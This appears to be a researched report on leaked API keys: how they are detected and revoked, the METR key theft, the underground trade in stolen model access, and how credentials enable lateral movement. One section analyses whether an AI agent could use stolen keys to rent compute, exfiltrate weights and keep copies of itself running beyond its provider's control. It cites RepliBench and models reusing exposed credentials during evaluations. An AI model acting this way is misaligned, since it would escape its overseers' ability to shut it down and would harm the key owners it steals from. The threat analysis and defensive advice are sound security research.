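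The number of leaked secrets that work also depends on when they are checked. GitGuardian and Google studied a million leaked private keys and matched 4.5% of them to trusted certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. Only 2,600 of the certificates were still valid in September 2025, but about half of the matched keys had belonged to a valid certificate when they leaked. Unlike certificates, many credentials don't expire automatically, and almost two-thirds of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

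Secret scanners miss real secrets and also flag strings that aren't secrets. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) tested nine scanners. GitHub's was the most precise, with 75% of its reports correct, but it found only 6% of the secrets in the test. The next two had 46% and 25% of their reports correct, and five had less than 7% correct. TruffleHog, which NVIDIA and Leon both used, detected about 83% of test secrets under realistic conditions in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026). Counts of working keys are therefore likely to be too low, while raw counts of matching strings can be far too high.

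GitGuardian's total of 28.65 million falls between these two types. For detectors that often make mistakes, the company counts a secret only if it judges the first occurrence to be valid. For those that recognise a distinctive format, it counts every detection. A machine-learning filter then removes likely false alarms, with a precision of about 99% according to the company's internal tests. The total therefore estimates how many real credentials people published, not how many an intruder could use today.

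The new filter also lowered GitGuardian's count for 2024. The company originally reported 23,770,171 secrets for that year, a figure quoted in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026). The 34% growth it now gives for 2025 implies about 21.4 million for 2024, or 10% fewer. The count fell because GitGuardian reprocessed its older data with the new filter, which was the right way to make the years comparable. Comparing the two published totals would give growth of about 20%.

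GitGuardian, Wiz and Truffle Security all sell products that find secrets, so they benefit when the problem looks large, and this shows most in what they emphasize. GitGuardian reports in its summary that Claude Code users leak secrets at twice the normal rate, but only the detailed charts show that the difference had disappeared by December. The overall scale is easier to believe, because academic work has found similar rates. Dahlmanns and colleagues cite an earlier university study of 4 million GitHub repositories that found secrets in about 3.5% of them, not far below GitGuardian's recent figures of 4.6% and 5.6%.

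## How leaked keys are found and revoked, and why many stay usable

In 2022, GitGuardian collected leaked credentials and confirmed that they worked. It retested them in January 2025 and found that nearly 70% still worked, as did over 64% a year later. Better detection would not have fixed these leaks, because GitGuardian had already detected them all.

Before a leaked key stops working, someone has to notice it and tell its owner or the company that issued it. The owner or the company then has to revoke the key, and the owner has to replace it everywhere it was used. Any of these steps can fail, but the evidence suggests that the process often fails after the owner has received a warning.

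### Blocking a commit before publication

GitHub's push protection checks code for secrets while a developer is uploading it, and refuses the upload if it finds one. The developer removes the secret and tries again. No outsider has seen the secret, so the owner doesn't need to revoke it. GitHub began applying push protection by default to all public repositories in early 2024, according to its *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024).

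GitHub's push protection blocks only the kinds of secret that it can recognise with few false alarms, and a developer can override it by giving a reason, such as that the key is for testing, according to GitHub's *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories* (2023). GitHub's *About push protection* adds that an override raises no alert unless the repository has its own push protection turned on.

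GitHub can also be late to support new services. It didn't start automatically checking whether leaked DeepSeek keys still worked until March 2026, according to *GitHub Adds 37 New Secret Detectors in March*. That same month, GitHub began a preview that lets AI coding agents scan their own changes for secrets before committing.

In 2025, GitHub said push protection had blocked "millions" of secrets and was stopping several every minute. GitGuardian's count of new secrets in public commits that year averages about 55 a minute, so most leaks probably get through. The comparison is rough because GitGuardian also counts ordinary passwords, which have no fixed format for GitHub to recognise. GitGuardian believes push protection has helped keep the number of secrets per repository stable, but neither company appears to have compared similar projects with and without it.

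Some keys are never in the code a developer uploads. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched about 10 million popular websites for working keys to 14 services. Most of the keys they found were in JavaScript, the code a site sends to visitors' browsers, and 62% of those were in bundles, files that a build tool assembles just before the site goes live. A badly configured tool copies keys from the developer's private settings into the bundle. A scan of the repository would miss these keys, so Demir and colleagues recommend scanning the finished bundle as well.

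### Scanning what is already public

Precision is the share of a scanner's reports that are real secrets, and recall is the share of real secrets that it reports. Low precision wastes people's time and leads them to ignore alerts, while low recall leaves exposed keys undetected.

*A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* reports a recall of 6% for GitHub's scanner, which may understate how many secrets it finds. The study counted recall in two ways. It also gives the scanner a precision of 75% and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 48%. Together these imply a recall of about 35%, so the F1 score must use the more generous count. By the same calculation, the open-source scanner Gitleaks found about 86% of the secrets, although more than half of its reports were wrong. GitHub quotes the 75% precision in its publicity and denies that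 its scanner is "finding fewer secrets" than other tools, but the same study shows that it finds far fewer than Gitleaks.

How easily leaked keys can be found depends heavily on their format. Demir and colleagues used TruffleHog, which flagged about 2 million strings as possible keys, but only 1,748 (0.09%) worked. Nearly all the false alarms were tracking codes and other identifiers that the scanner flagged as GitHub tokens. But 85% of the possible Telegram keys worked, because Telegram's format is hard to confuse with anything else. Issuers can therefore make their customers' leaks much easier to find by choosing a distinctive format.

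A scanner can also reduce false alarms by testing each key with its issuer, but it may then miss real keys. Hugging Face sends email alerts only for verified secrets, and its *Secrets Scanning* warns that a network error can make a working key look invalid.

Newer scanners classify a string partly by the code around it. GitHub reports that its context-aware classifier raised the "weighted acceptance" of its alerts by 11.5%. Independent testing is difficult because there is little public test data. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) reports only one known public benchmark for the task, built from popular GitHub repositories. A scanner that does well on that benchmark could do much worse on notebooks or chat logs.

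### Telling the owner

GitGuardian automatically emails developers when it finds a secret in their public commits. It sent 2.5 million of these emails in 2025. Two academic teams have measured what owners do after such a warning.

El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich (2025), in *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed*, searched publicly accessible cloud storage and found 215 working credentials, 160 of which they traced to an owner. A volunteer incident-response group helped them look for a suitable contact for each, preferably someone on the security team. After five months, the owners had acted in 95 of the 160 cases (59%). They had revoked the credential in 70 (44%), and in the other 25 they had restricted access to the file but left the key working.

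Demir and colleagues worked on a larger scale, sending 9,746 emails, mostly to generic addresses. Although 58% of the emails bounced, they eventually reached 71% of the websites on their list. Two weeks after the first emails, half of the reported keys had disappeared from the websites, compared with about 10% in a month without a warning. But of 1,175 keys that had worked at the start, 865 (74%) still did, and 660 still worked after 172 days.

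That means owners or issuers had revoked 44% of the keys, the same share as in the study of cloud storage. The match is probably a coincidence, because the two teams contacted people in very different ways. Still, both results suggest that more than half of the keys keep working for months after someone warns the owner.

Changing how owners are notified might help somewhat. Maass, Clement and Hollick (2021), in *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day*, contacted 1,359 operators of German websites that were leaking information, including cryptographic keys and whole databases, and found that letters worked better than email. El Yadmani and colleagues think the reputation of the incident-response group made owners more willing to act. Neither approach would be practical for millions of leaks a year.

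Some owners do nothing because they believe the key is harmless. A few of those who replied to Demir and colleagues said their keys could only read public information, and several were wrong. One developed firmware for radio transmitters, which manufacturers around the world use in drones and toys. The developer first said that the exposed GitHub token could only read public code, then checked and found that it gave full access. Anyone who had copied the token could have altered the firmware. The developer revoked the token and found no sign that anyone had changed the firmware.

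Other owners already know about the leak. Around 14 of the 70 people who replied said they knew, and one had disguised the key so that scanners wouldn't flag it.

### Telling the issuer

Reporting a leak to the issuer can be much more effective than reporting it to the owner. In a study of leaked private keys, GitGuardian and Google sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations whose website certificates were at risk, and fewer than 10% responded. The two companies then told the certificate authorities, which issue these certificates, and the authorities revoked all of them.

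GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners* explains that GitHub routinely searches public repositories, discussions, wikis and some software packages for keys issued by companies in its partner programme, and alerts the issuer directly when it finds one. The issuer checks the key and decides whether to revoke it, issue a new one or contact the customer. Hundreds of issuers belong to the programme, including AWS, Google Cloud, Meta and OpenAI.

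Members make different choices at that point. In October 2024 the business software company HubSpot began deactivating any of its tokens that appeared in public GitHub repositories (*Public Beta*, 2024). Unkey, which provides API keys for other companies' products, emails the owner but leaves the key working to keep customers' production systems running, according to its *GitHub Secret Scanning* page. However, Unkey promises "automatic revocation" in the page's introduction. A third option is quarantine, in which the issuer blocks the most dangerous actions, such as creating new users, and allows the rest until the owner has a replacement.

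A code host can revoke its own tokens but has to rely on other issuers to revoke theirs. GitLab's *Automatic response to leaked secrets* says that GitLab immediately revokes its own leaked personal access tokens, but only notifies AWS, Google Cloud and Postman about theirs. This automatic response is available only on the Ultimate plan.

Some evidence suggests that the issuer's policy affects how long leaked keys stay usable, although nobody has isolated its effect. Demir and colleagues found that 55% of the AWS keys stopped working within two weeks of the first emails, but only one Telegram key did. In public Hugging Face datasets, Ayrey found 221,303 working credentials but no working tokens for npm or PyPI, the main public sites for JavaScript and Python packages. Quick revocation by both sites could explain this, but Ayrey did not investigate the cause.

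Issuer alerts also miss many keys. Ayrey's scan found 349 working GitHub tokens and 742 working OpenAI keys, although GitHub revokes its own tokens in public repositories and OpenAI belongs to the partner programme. Many of these had probably leaked through web pages or chat logs, which GitHub doesn't scan. Some services use keys in two parts, and GitHub alerts the issuer only if it finds both parts in the same file. This avoids alerts about useless halves, but an intruder can still combine halves from two files.

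### Letting the finder revoke the key

Ayrey points out that nobody can realistically email 221,303 owners one at a time. For Hugging Face's own tokens, nobody has to. Anyone who finds one can submit it to a public endpoint (an address that programs can send requests to), even without any rights over the account, and the company immediately revokes it everywhere. Hugging Face emails the owner, who has to create a new token to restore access.

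The design leaves little room for abuse. Only someone who already has a token can submit it, and that person could have used it instead. The endpoint gives the same reply whether or not the token exists, so a thief can't use it to find out which stolen tokens work. It accepts many tokens at once, so researchers who find hundreds can report them together. A malicious finder could still cause an outage by revoking a token that a company's systems depend on, but this is usually much less harmful than what the finder could have done with a token that has write access. The comparison is less clear for a read-only token, though the owner at least learns of the leak from the outage.

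GitHub (2026) offers a similar service for its own tokens and extended it in March 2026 to the tokens that applications use on behalf of their users. It accepts 60 requests an hour without a login, with up to 1,000 tokens in each, so one person could revoke 60,000 tokens in an hour. GitHub can't restore a revoked token, so the owner has to replace any token revoked by mistake.

These services solve the problem of finding and persuading owners, but only for tokens issued by companies that offer them. There seem to be no published figures on how many people use the services.

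### Why deleting the file doesn't help

Hiding or deleting the exposed file is a common response to a leak. In the developer survey *Pushed by Accident* (2022), 54% of participants mentioned revoking or renewing a leaked secret as a remedy, 17% mentioned cleaning the repository's history, and 11% mentioned removing the secret only from the current code.

Rewriting a repository's history is more thorough than deleting the current file, but copies can still remain on the code host's servers. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a project that had removed a list of identifying terms from its current files but left it in the previous commit, which was already published. The project's automatic check had approved every commit because it looked only at the changes being added. The developers decided against rewriting the history because the host might have kept the old data for an unknown time, so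 they deleted the whole repository and started a new one. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (2025) also found that secrets can remain discoverable after their owners rewrite the history, and warns that many organisations may consider the incident closed once they have done so.

Even deleting the repository doesn't remove copies that other people have made. In Ayrey's scan, 44% of the working credentials were in more than one dataset, and 19,380 were in ten or more. Someone had pasted a key for a blockchain service into a ChatGPT conversation, which became part of a public collection of chat logs. Other people reused the collection until the key was in 1,131 datasets. The key's owner has no practical way to remove all those copies but could make them useless by revoking the key.

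Hidden files can also reappear. El Yadmani and colleagues found a government body's AWS credentials, which gave access to 230 storage areas, in a public file. The owner restricted access to the file the day after being warned. Six days later it was public again, perhaps because an automated system had republished it with the old settings. The owner hid it again, but the credentials still worked a month later. Keys may also have reappeared on the websites that Demir and colleagues monitored, where the number of visible keys rose from 706 after two weeks to 1,019 after 172 days.

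### Why owners hesitate to revoke

Revoking a key stops every program that uses it, including the owner's. This hardly matters for a key in a student's old notebook, but a company's key may be in build systems, container images and the settings of several contractors, and often no one has a complete list. Revoking it could cause an immediate outage that colleagues will notice, while leaving it active risks a theft that may never happen. GitGuardian concludes that many teams choose to "do nothing" for this reason, and El Yadmani and colleagues suggest the same explanation for owners who hid a file but did not revoke the key in it.

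GitHub's *Secret scanning* (2024), which announced a way to report a leaked token directly from an alert, also tells users to consider replacing the token before reporting it "to prevent breaking workflows". This advice is reasonable for a key in a private repository, but not for one that is already public.

Large organisations may find revocation especially hard. Demir and colleagues found that the most popular websites revoked keys less often than moderately popular ones. They suggest that a large site may use the same key in many complicated processes. The least popular sites also revoked fewer keys, perhaps because they had no one with the time or expertise to do it.

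Cleaning up leaked secrets can take a long time, even for a company that makes a secret scanner. GitHub once found more than 20,000 secrets in its roughly 15,000 repositories, and it reports that dealing with all the alerts took nine months.

Many leaked keys probably belong to abandoned projects whose owners no longer read the warnings. These owners would lose nothing by revoking the keys, so fear of an outage doesn't explain why the keys still work. An issuer could revoke them with little risk of disruption, especially if its records show that nobody has used them for months.

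### How many keys work at any one time

The number of exposed keys that work at a given moment depends on how fast new ones leak and how long each one lasts. If both stay roughly constant, the relationship is simple:

*live exposed keys = working keys leaked per day × average number of days until revocation*

This is Little's law, from queueing theory. In the same way, a hospital that admits ten patients a day and keeps each for five days has about fifty patients at any time.

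GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 leaked keys for AI services in 2025, or about 3,493 a day. The number that worked when they leaked is unknown. Among secrets in MCP configuration files, the share that worked was 8.8%, so the table uses 10% as a cautious assumption and 100% as an upper limit.

| Average time to revocation | Live keys if 10% work when they leak | Live keys if all of them do |
|---|---|---|
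| One day | 349 | 3,493 |
| One year | 127,511 | 1,275,105 |
| 7.8 years | About 1 million | About 10 million |

Reducing the average lifetime of a leaked key from a year to a day cuts the number of live leaked keys by a factor of 365, whatever share of them worked to begin with. Developers would have to prevent more than 99.7% of leaks to get the same result without shortening key lifetimes.

The average lifetime of 7.8 years is estimated from GitGuardian's finding that 64% of keys leaked in 2022 still worked in January 2026. The estimate assumes that owners revoke a constant fraction of the remaining keys each year. The share still working after *t* years is then e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the revocation rate, and the average lifetime is 1/*r*. By January 2026 the keys had been public for about three and a half years on average. Setting e^(−3.5*r*) equal to 0.64 gives a rate of about 0.128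 a year and an average lifetime of 7.8 years.

The bottom row of the table is almost certainly too high for AI keys. Leaks of these keys rose by 81% in 2025, so most are recent and the total has not had time to build up. If leaks had always grown at that rate, the 10% assumption would give about 230,000 live keys at the end of 2025 instead of 1 million. GitGuardian's 2022 sample also dates mostly from before ChatGPT's release, and owners may treat today's AI keys differently.

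The assumption of a constant revocation rate is doubtful too, because GitGuardian's own figures suggest that the rate is falling. Owners revoked about 13% of the remaining keys each year until January 2025, but only about 9% in the following year. The slowdown is clearer in the study by Demir and colleagues, where 660 of the 1,175 keys still worked on day 172. Only about 27 would have still worked if the revocation rate of the first two weeks had continued.

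This pattern would arise if some owners revoke a key as soon as they learn of the leak and others never do. In the extreme case, 36% of owners revoke at once and 64% never revoke, which fits GitGuardian's result for 2026 as well as a constant revocation rate does. After seven years, however, a constant rate would leave 41% of the keys working, while the mixture would leave 64%. El Yadmani and colleagues cite a Truffle Security estimate that owners never revoke 74% of leaked secrets, which is closer to the mixture.

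If leaked keys are roughly a mixture of those revoked quickly and those neglected for years, faster action by the responsible owners would barely change the average lifetime. Suppose that 36% of keys last one day and the other 64% last ten years, until the service closes or the account disappears. The average lifetime is then 6.4 years, and it would still be about 6.4 years if the quick owners took an hour instead of a day. If issuers revoked half of the neglected keys within a day, the average would fall to 3.2 years, and the number of live keys would eventually halve too.

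## What a leaked compute or model key pays for

Thieves have used leaked keys for AI models to run up charges of tens of thousands of dollars a day. They also sell the access, and an AI agent could in principle use it to keep itself running.

### Calling a model, running code and starting machines

A key from a model provider usually lets its holder send text to a model and receive a reply. The model runs on the provider's machines, and the key doesn't give a thief control of them. An agent using such a key still needs a computer elsewhere to run the program that sends the requests and carries out the model's instructions.

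A login key for a server lets its holder run code on an existing machine, using its processors. The holder may also be able to read the machine's files, including any other credentials stored there. If the owner pays a fixed rent, the theft doesn't raise the bill, so a spending alert won't reveal it.

Broader cloud keys can start new machines, each adding to the bill, until the account reaches its limits. Some can also create users and issue new keys, which may keep working after the owner revokes the original. The owner therefore has to find everything the thief created with the stolen key.

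An AWS key may permit any or none of these things, depending on its settings. Its format doesn't show which, so a thief has to try the key to find out.

Even a key that only calls models can give an attacker access to more than the models when the owner's agents use the same account. *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (Zorz, 2026) describes a laboratory test in which researchers at Darktrace, a security company, used stolen Claude keys to steer a copy of Claude Code and extract a 1 GB file. The file left through Anthropic's own API, so a company that watches only for connections to unfamiliar servers could miss the theft.

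### Keys with more rights than they need

Palo Alto Networks, another security company, examined more than 680,000 users, roles and services in the cloud accounts of 200 organisations for its 2022 *Cloud Threat Report*. It found that 99% of these users, roles and services had permissions they hadn't used for 60 days. This probably overstates the problem, because people may need some permissions only rarely, such as the right to restore a backup. The figure also doesn't distinguish between an unused right to read one file and an unused right to start a thousand machines.

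A key can gain rights after its owner has published it. Google used to tell developers that keys for services such as Maps were safe to include in public web pages. In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets* (2026), Truffle Security reported that these keys could also call Gemini once someone enabled it in the same project. It found nearly 3,000 public keys with this access. A review of each key's rights when it was created would have found nothing wrong.

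There is less evidence for machine-learning platforms. Ayrey found hundreds of live Hugging Face tokens with write access, but could not tell from the scan how many of their owners needed that access. No survey of tokens for GPU platforms such as Modal seems to exist.

### The theft of METR's API key

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks, has published a detailed account of losing a key that had narrow access to data but no spending limit. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal rented machine and had deliberately put the agents' control panel on the public internet, behind a Google login. But the application was "vibe-coded", meaning an AI had written it with little human review, and a flaw silently turned the login off, leaving the panel open to anyone for several days.

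The machine held a key to METR's general account for public models. METR suspects the attacker was searching newly registered websites for AI applications that might contain such keys. The attacker got an agent to reveal its key and also added a login key to the machine, which would have let them return even after the researcher repaired the panel. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

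METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed sooner. Its staff often run very large tests, and tests of unreleased models produce so many spurious errors that a few more didn't look suspicious. Its internal dashboard didn't show all users the requests that the provider had refused for exceeding the rate limit. The credits were also free, so there was no natural ceiling on spending, and METR couldn't set a limit on that type of key at the time. The lack of a bill may have mattered most, since a paying customer would have had to explain the charge to someone.

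When staff realised the extra usage didn't belong to any test, they traced it to the researcher's machine. They revoked all the researcher's access, shut the machine down, replaced every credential on it, wiped the researcher's laptop and informed the AI company concerned. An outside security firm, Calif, checked the findings, and the investigation found no compromise beyond the one key.

METR then tightened its rules on putting its credentials on personal machines and introduced a security review for applications that researchers want to make public. It added spending alerts to keys where possible and removed alerts that were mostly noise. It has since shortened the lifetime of its credentials, started monitoring for unusual use of keys, and hired a head of security.

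METR's limits on data access kept the thief from reaching confidential information or unreleased models, because the researcher had no access to them. METR also holds keys to non-public models and to models without their usual safeguards, and losing one of those could have been far more serious than losing credits. But the researcher's side project used a key that could spend without limit on the whole organisation's account. Applying least privilege to a model key has to include limiting what it can spend as well as what data it can reach.

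A second campaign followed in May. The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026) describes it as an attempt to gain access to leading AI models. METR is less certain. It says it received a tip about attackers who seemed to want money and "may have been looking" for such access. The attackers used agents heavily to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and also tried to trick its staff into giving up credentials.

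METR's account supports the reports that this campaign failed, though narrowly, to reach internal data. METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database of test results, and a bug made unpublished results accessible. The database also contained some sensitive data that should not have been there. The attackers probed this service in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug. METR took the service offline early in the campaign and restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, which an independent researcher later reported.

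### The trade in stolen model access

METR doesn't say what the thief did with $600,000 worth of model calls. The thief may have sold them, because there is a market for cheap access to models.

One early case became public in 2025, when Microsoft acted against a group it calls Storm-2139. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* recounts that the group collected exposed keys belonging to Microsoft's customers and used them to produce deepfakes and explicit images for profit. Those customers paid for the computing, and the group's activity appeared under their names.

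Thieves can also get keys from infected computers. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* examined data collected by infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved logins from the computers they infect. Sellers package this data and offer it on criminal forums and messaging services. It includes API keys and session tokens, the strings that keep a browser logged in after the user enters a password. In one collection, Okta found thousands of tokens in a common format, nearly 18% of which contained personal information such as names and phone numbers.

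Many of the buyers are probably ordinary users. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* reports that some want a bargain and many are in China, where Anthropic's and OpenAI's services aren't directly available. Okta's researchers infer this from the buyers' email providers and the services they use to disguise their location, and call it "highly probable". There are more Chinese-language offers than English-language ones, and they are larger.

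Other buyers want models with fewer restrictions. AI companies offer special accounts to verified security teams, whose legitimate work involves requests that a model would otherwise refuse. ReliaQuest, a security company, found a forum seller who offered such accounts for $140 and later raised the price to $600, citing high demand. The seller also advertised ordinary API keys at 80% off and welcomed customers who used "self-replicating AI agents", though the advertisement isn't evidence that any such customers exist.

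By October 2026, at least one seller had built an automated hacking tool that runs on stolen keys. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the tool, which the security company Bitsight found when it studied thousands of posts on 16 criminal forums from February to August. The buyer supplies stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models, sets a budget and gives the tool a list of targets. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which Bitsight could not verify.

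Pogorelec writes that this arrangement avoids the provider's safety training. It's not clear how, because a stolen key normally reaches the same model as a paid one. The more obvious advantages are that someone else pays and that the provider records the activity under the key owner's account. If the provider detects the misuse and blocks the account, the hacker can switch to another stolen key.

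One reseller in Bitsight's study charged $0.053 per million input tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) for GLM, a Chinese model, compared with $1.12 from the official API. The 95% discount looks suspicious but doesn't prove theft, because the reseller could run GLM, whose weights are public, on its own machines, or pass off a smaller, cheaper model as GLM. A similar discount on a closed commercial model would be better evidence, since only the developer and its partners can run one.

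In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed their speed and low cost to hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The statement doesn't include figures for how many attackers bought access from resellers and how many ran open models, which need no stolen key.

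### How soon someone uses an exposed key

Researchers measure how quickly thieves act by publishing keys on purpose and recording what happens. Cabra describes an experiment by the security company Entro, which posted working AWS keys on GitHub, Reddit and the text-sharing site Pastebin. On average, someone first tried a key 17 minutes after it was posted, and the fastest attempt came after 9 minutes. Entro doesn't give the number of keys, so the average may be based on only a few.

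Most of the activity came from automated programs, but some seemed to come from people using a browser. One visitor checked how much the account was spending, probably to estimate its value, and another listed the AI models available. Visitors then made hundreds of attempts to use the models, which all failed because Entro had restricted the keys.

hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, reports a later test with canary tokens, which are decoy credentials that give no real access and raise an alarm when someone tries them. Over six days in August and September 2026, someone collected 52 or 53 decoy AWS keys (the post gives both numbers) from machines that seemed to be carelessly protected. The thief tried stolen keys on Amazon's cheapest AI model within ten seconds of taking them, and AWS refused every request. The post's summary says this happened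 after each theft, but the details cover only two occasions.

Entro measured its 17 minutes from when it posted a key, so that figure includes the time thieves needed to find it. The ten seconds in the later test started when the thief took the key. Together, the two figures suggest that thieves spend most of the time finding a key and almost none trying it. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes a similar warning from the NCSC, that attackers can find a forgotten key in minutes when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

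Both experiments put keys where thieves were likely to look. A key in an old notebook or a large dataset might go unused for much longer. But keys can also leak from places their owners consider private. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes putting canary tokens in two million prompts to AI services. The tokens revealed three breaches at providers, the theft of prompts, and cases in which a service kept prompts despite a setting that was supposed to prevent it. An agent that reads a key while working may send it to the model's provider in such a prompt.

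### How large the loss can get

A simple formula gives the most that a thief can add to the owner's bill:

*largest loss = the smaller of (a) the amount left under the spending cap and (b) the spending rate × the time to detect and revoke*

Suppose a thief spends $1,000 an hour and the account has $10,000 left under its cap. The thief would reach the cap after ten hours, so an owner who takes 24 hours to notice the theft and revoke the key would lose $10,000 instead of $24,000. Responding in 12 hours rather than 24 would save nothing, but responding in four would keep the loss to $4,000, with or without the cap.

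Actual spending rates have been about this high. The thief at METR used an average of about $29,000 a day. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports that a small development company in Mexico was billed $82,314 after about two days of unauthorised use of Gemini in February 2026. That is about $41,000 a day. Cabra cites an estimate of more than $46,000 a day for an attacker who goes undetected.

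The Mexican company normally spent about $180 a month, or $6 a day, so the thief was spending nearly 7,000 times as fast. At that rate, the thief would have reached a $500 cap in about 18 minutes. Few small companies could detect a theft and revoke a key in that time, so the cap is the more important of the two limits for them. METR had no cap, so its loss depended on how long the theft took to discover.

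A monthly cap resets each month, so if the owner never revokes the key, a $1,000 cap allows a loss of $6,000 in half a year. The formula holds only if the provider enforces the cap immediately and the thief can't raise it. If the key can be used to create other keys, the thief can keep spending until the owner has revoked all of them. No spending cap limits the losses from stolen data or damage to other people's systems.

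### Whether an agent could get and keep compute

To run on someone else's account, an agent would need to find a key, work out what it permits, start a machine and keep running after the owner noticed. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested many of these skills with 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks covered obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of a protected system, setting up a copy on new machines and keeping it running there.

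Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 of them on the hardest versions of the tasks. This is a generous standard. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, which passes one half when *p* is only about 7%. Such a low rate could still be enough for an agent with a long list of leaked keys, because the agent loses little when an attempt on one key fails.

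The models could rent machines from cloud providers and copy weights out of systems with simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that some providers require of new customers, and to set up copies that ran reliably for long. The study concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. A stolen key gets around the identity check, because its owner has already passed it and added a payment method. But it makes copies harder to keep running, because the owner can revoke the key at any time.

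Scores on the institute's self-replication tests rose quickly. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said two leading models had passed more than 60% of the tests. It still thought an attempt at self-replication was unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had not seen a model try to copy itself spontaneously.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in summer 2026, in most cases by basic means that included reusing exposed credentials. METR said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

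Criminals' agents also need less guidance than they used to. Johnson reports a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker simply asked a model to find a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina, and the agent did so within 90 minutes. The case is evidence of skill at breaking in, but weak evidence on whether an agent could support itself, because a person chose the target and supplied the software and computing power.

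Neither the summer incidents nor the Argentine case tested whether an agent could keep compute for weeks, which would require replacing keys as owners revoked them. If the agent gained one usable key a week and each lasted three weeks, as METR's did, it would have about three at a time. But it would be competing with automated thieves who try keys within minutes, and their spending could prompt an owner to revoke a key that the agent was using quietly.

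### Paying for calls and hosting a copy

A stolen model key can pay for more copies of an agent built on a closed commercial model, but it doesn't give the agent the model's weights, which stay on the provider's machines. The provider can therefore stop all these copies by blocking the keys they use, if it can identify those keys.

To host a copy, an agent needs the weights and enough GPUs to hold them in memory. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, occupies 140 GB. An H100 GPU has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs two, which cost about $9 an hour at Modal's price of $4.29 each. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, occupies 1,000 GB and needs at least 13 H100s. Servers commonly hold eight GPUs, so it would take two servers, with 16 GPUs in total, at about $1,650 a day. Modal's entry-level plan allows only ten GPUs at once, so an agent with a token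 from such an account could not use it to host the larger model.

This is much less than the thief at METR spent on calls each day. That daily amount would have rented about 280 H100s at Modal's price, but METR's credits could be used only for calls.

Anyone can download the weights of an open model, while those of a closed model are hard to obtain. Pogorelec reports that mentions of open models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply on criminal forums in 2026. People who run these models on rented servers have no model provider to check their requests or ban their accounts. An agent based on an open model could use a stolen compute key to run itself this way. Only the company renting out the servers and the company being billed for them through the stolen key could then shut it down.

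## How access to one account leads to another

How far a thief can move from one account to others depends on who keeps which credentials where. Researchers study this movement, called lateral movement, by drawing the accounts as a graph, a diagram of points joined by arrows.

### Measuring the reach of a credential

Each point in the graph is an account. An arrow runs from X to Y if anyone with access to X can read a stored credential for Y. The reach of a credential is the set of other accounts its holder can get to by following arrows from the account it opens.

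Suppose six accounts are connected by arrows from A to B, A to C, B to D, C to D, D to E and D to F. A leak at A reaches the other five. The table shows what happens when the owner removes some of the stored credentials. The last column gives the total reach of all six accounts, a fair measure if any of them could leak first.

| Stored credentials removed | Accounts within reach of A | Total reach of all six accounts |
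|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 13 |
| A's credential for B | 4 | 12 |
| B's credential for D | 5 | 10 |
| A's credentials for B and C | 0 | 8 |
| B's and C's credentials for D | 2 | 4 |

Removing A's credential for B achieves little because a thief can still go through C. Removing both credentials from A makes a leak there harmless to the other accounts, but a leak at B or C would still reach D, E and F. Removing both credentials for D leaves only two accounts within reach of A and gives the lowest total reach of any pair of removals. The owner should therefore start with the keys to accounts like D, which can be reached from several accounts and lead to others. If B and C store copies of the same key to D, revoking it once removes both arrows.

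Putting a new key in the same place as the old one restores the link between the two accounts. An owner who knows that a thief has been in A should revoke the keys to D immediately, but put new ones in B and C only after securing those accounts, because otherwise the thief can read the replacements.

The graph can overstate the danger, since a stored key may have expired or may permit very little. It also leaves out other ways into an account, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password.

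### From privilege graphs to identity snowballs

This kind of analysis dates back to at least 1994, when Dacier and Deswarte's *Privilege Graph* showed that, for a common class of access rules, finding out whether a user could ever gain a particular right is a matter of finding a path through a graph. Each point in the graph is a set of rights, and an arrow from one set to another means that anyone who can get the first can also get the second. Earlier researchers had proved that no program can answer the same question for every possible set of access rules.

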